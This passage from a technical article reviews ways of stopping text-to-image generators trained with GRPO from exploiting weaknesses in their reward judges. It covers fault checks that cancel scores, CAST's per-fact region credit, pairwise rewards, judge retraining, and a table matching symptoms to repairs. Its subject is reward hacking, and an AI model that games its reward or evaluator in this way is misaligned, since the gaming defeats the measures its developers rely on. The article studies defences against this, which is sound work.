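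With the preference model trained on Arena votes, these questions raised the Gemini win rate from 0.589 to 0.642. Asking them about every prompt gave only 0.605 and flattened backgrounds that the prompt had not specified. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the gain was much smaller, from 0.556 to 0.563. The questions are worded so that "yes" is the answer for a clean image, so a judge biased toward "yes" will overlook unwanted objects. A team could easily correct this weakness.

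Ban and colleagues then wrote a check for each of the two faults that recurred among the 205 failures they had examined. The first tests whether a single image is free of garbled, meaningless or unintentionally repeated text. The second tests whether the generator has drifted towards photographs when the prompt asks for a drawing or another non-photographic style. Drift can't be judged from one image, so this check compares each image with one that the frozen starting generator made from the same prompt. The judge compares each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position.

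If either check finds a fault, it cancels any positive preference score:

adjusted preference = z − v × max(z, 0),

where z is the image's preference score relative to the batch average and v is 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise. An attractive image with garbled text drops from 1.5 to 0, for example, while an unattractive one stays at −0.5. An image without faults earns no bonus. When Ban and colleagues tried giving a bonus for passing the checks, the Gemini win rate fell from 0.635 to 0.526, which supports their view that a bonus becomes one more target to exploit.

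The measured effect of the checks on overall quality was close to zero:

| Training | Win rate, Gemini | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| without the checks | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| with the checks | 0.635 | 0.567 |
| average of both generators' weights | 0.660 | 0.572 |

The difference between the first two rows is well within chance. But with the checks, clean text accounted for 9% of the generator's wins instead of 3%, and faithfulness to the prompt for 16% instead of 9%. Ban and colleagues don't report how often garbled text or photographic drift occurred with and without the checks, which a team would most want to know.

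Averaging the two trained generators' weights gave the best results, including 0.601 on the 791 outside prompts, compared with 0.563 for each generator alone. Blind votes on Arena confirmed that the whole method improved the generator, with ratings of 1,133 for the starting generator, 1,190 for the version without the checks and 1,202 for the averaged version. The vote didn't include the version with the checks alone, so it can't show how much the checks contributed. All the training results come from a single run of each method.

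These checks cover only known faults. After such a repair, the team has to inspect the new generator as carefully as it did the old one, because the new one may have learned to exploit another weakness in the reward.

### More precise questions

GenEval 2, which Kamath and colleagues released in 2025, asks a vision-language model a question about the image for each fact in the prompt. Its 800 prompts contain between 3 and 10 facts each, covering objects, counts, attributes, actions and positions. The score for each question is the total probability that the model gives to acceptable forms of the right answer. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, the score adds the probabilities of "four" and "4".

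Asking a model "How many giraffes are there?" and scoring the image by the probability of the requested number penalizes surplus objects. Suppose the prompt requests four giraffes and the image contains five. If the model gives "five" a probability of 0.8 and "four" 0.15, the image scores 0.15, whereas the question "Are there four giraffes?" might still get a confident "yes". This helps only if the model can count, and current models often can't.

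In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) compared GenEval 2 with PickScore on 307,772 images from four strong generators. The two metrics ranked pairs of images from the same prompt in the same order only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A preference model is therefore a poor guide to whether such generators follow their prompts. PickScore's values were also close together, so GRPO has mostly small differences to magnify.

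CAST, their training method, uses the GenEval 2 scoring to tell training both which fact failed and where. A frozen copy of Qwen3-VL-8B scores each fact in 16 images per prompt, and each fact gets its own advantage. The same model also produces a heat map of the image regions it attends to when it reads the words for that fact. For each small patch p of the image, CAST then calculates

patch advantage = sum over facts of (advantage of fact k × heat-map weight of fact k at p).

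Suppose an image earns an advantage of +1 for having the right number of giraffes and −1 for a bench of the wrong colour. On a giraffe patch, the two heat maps might have weights of 2.0 and 0.2, so the patch gets 2.0 − 0.2 = +1.8. On a bench patch, weights of 0.1 and 2.5 would give 0.1 − 2.5 = −2.4. Training then reinforces the giraffes and discourages the bench, instead of applying one number to the whole image.

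CAST adds random variation only in the early steps, where the layout forms. On FLUX.2-dev, it takes 32.9 hours of H200 processor time, only slightly more than the 32.4 hours for ordinary GRPO.

| FLUX.2-dev | GenEval 2 | Counting | Position | Qwen-Image-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 83.2 | 66.2 | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO, average of the same scores | 84.5 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 52.7 |
| CAST | 86.0 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 53.4 |

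When Yu and Lu shuffled the heat maps among the facts, the GenEval 2 score fell to 85.0, so matching each fact to its region accounts for much of the advantage over ordinary GRPO. But the model that scored GenEval 2 was also the judge in training, and no other judge confirmed the gains in counting and position. Qwen-Image-Bench measures overall quality, and the small rise in its score suggests only that CAST didn't damage the images. The run also lasted only 128 updates, while the GenEval runs that collapsed lasted hundreds or thousands of steps.

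CAST doesn't detect malformed objects either. A melted bench can still be red and in the right place, and its patches then get a positive advantage. A judge that locates defects could give those patches a negative advantage. Yu and Lu cite a 2025 method, *Focus-N-Fix*, that finds problem regions and directs training to them, but it uses a single heat map for the whole image. Combining a defect map with CAST's maps for each fact is a natural next step, though Yu and Lu didn't test it.

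### Comparing pairs and retraining the judge

*Pref-GRPO* has a preference model compare every pair of images in a group and uses each image's share of wins as its reward. This avoids the problem of nearly equal scores, because win rates are spread widely between 0 and 1. However, it takes much more computation, since a group of 24 images needs 276 comparisons instead of 24 individual scores.

Pairwise comparison also can't remove a consistent bias. If the comparing model favours vivid colour even slightly in every pair, the most vivid image wins all its comparisons and gets a reward of 1. Pairwise comparison is therefore most useful when a model judges images more accurately by comparing two than by scoring each separately, which a team can test on its labelled pairs before training. To confirm a gain, the team needs a different judge, such as the Gemini model behind UniGenBench, because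 the comparing model's win rate would only measure the training target again.

A team can also retrain the judge as the generator changes. After a period of training, people label the images that the judge wrongly accepted, such as tables with a vase, and the team adds them to the judge's training data. This is the most direct repair for a lookalike because it removes the error instead of penalising its effects. Ban and colleagues did one round of something similar by hand when they turned their 205 failures into two checks.

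Training the judge against the generator, by teaching it to tell generated images from real photographs, would avoid the need for labelling. But the judge would learn whatever separates the two sets. If the photographs are sharper, it will reward sharpness and may ignore whether an image shows the four giraffes its prompt asked for. This approach would also need a separate check that images match their prompts, and a final test using a judge that wasn't used to train either model.

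### Matching repairs to symptoms

In the table, "tested" means someone trained a generator with the change and measured or inspected the result. "Inferred" means the match follows from how the judge works.

| Symptom | Change most likely to remove it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extra copies of a requested object | Require the exact number, or ask "how many?" and score the number | Inferred; exact rules have improved counting, but without separate figures for surplus objects |
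| Objects that nobody requested | Ask about additions when the prompt is strict | Tested by overall win rate, not by counting the objects |
| Malformed or fused objects | Add ArtifactReward | Tested with judges not used in training |
| Words in place of objects | Cover the writing before scoring, unless the prompt asks for text | Inferred |
| Garbled text | Cancel the preference reward when it appears | Tested; more wins on text, no overall gain |
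| Garish colour | Add ArtifactReward to the preference reward | Tested by inspection |
| Photographs in place of drawings | Compare with the starting generator's image | Tested together with the garbled-text check; no overall gain |
| Oversized, centred subjects | Use a pass-or-fail rule instead of the detector's confidence | Inferred |
| The same layout every time | Favour good images that differ from the rest of their group, as GARDO does | Tested, but only with the embedding model used in training |
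| Wrong colours or positions | Score each fact separately and credit its region, as CAST does | Tested, but only with the training judge |
| A lookalike accepted as the object | Retrain or replace the judge, using labelled examples | Inferred |
| Noise, blur or a general loss of quality | Add a quality reward; if none is reliable, limit the generator with GRPO-Guard, GARDO or a KL penalty | The limits are tested with judges not used in training; the quality reward is inferred |
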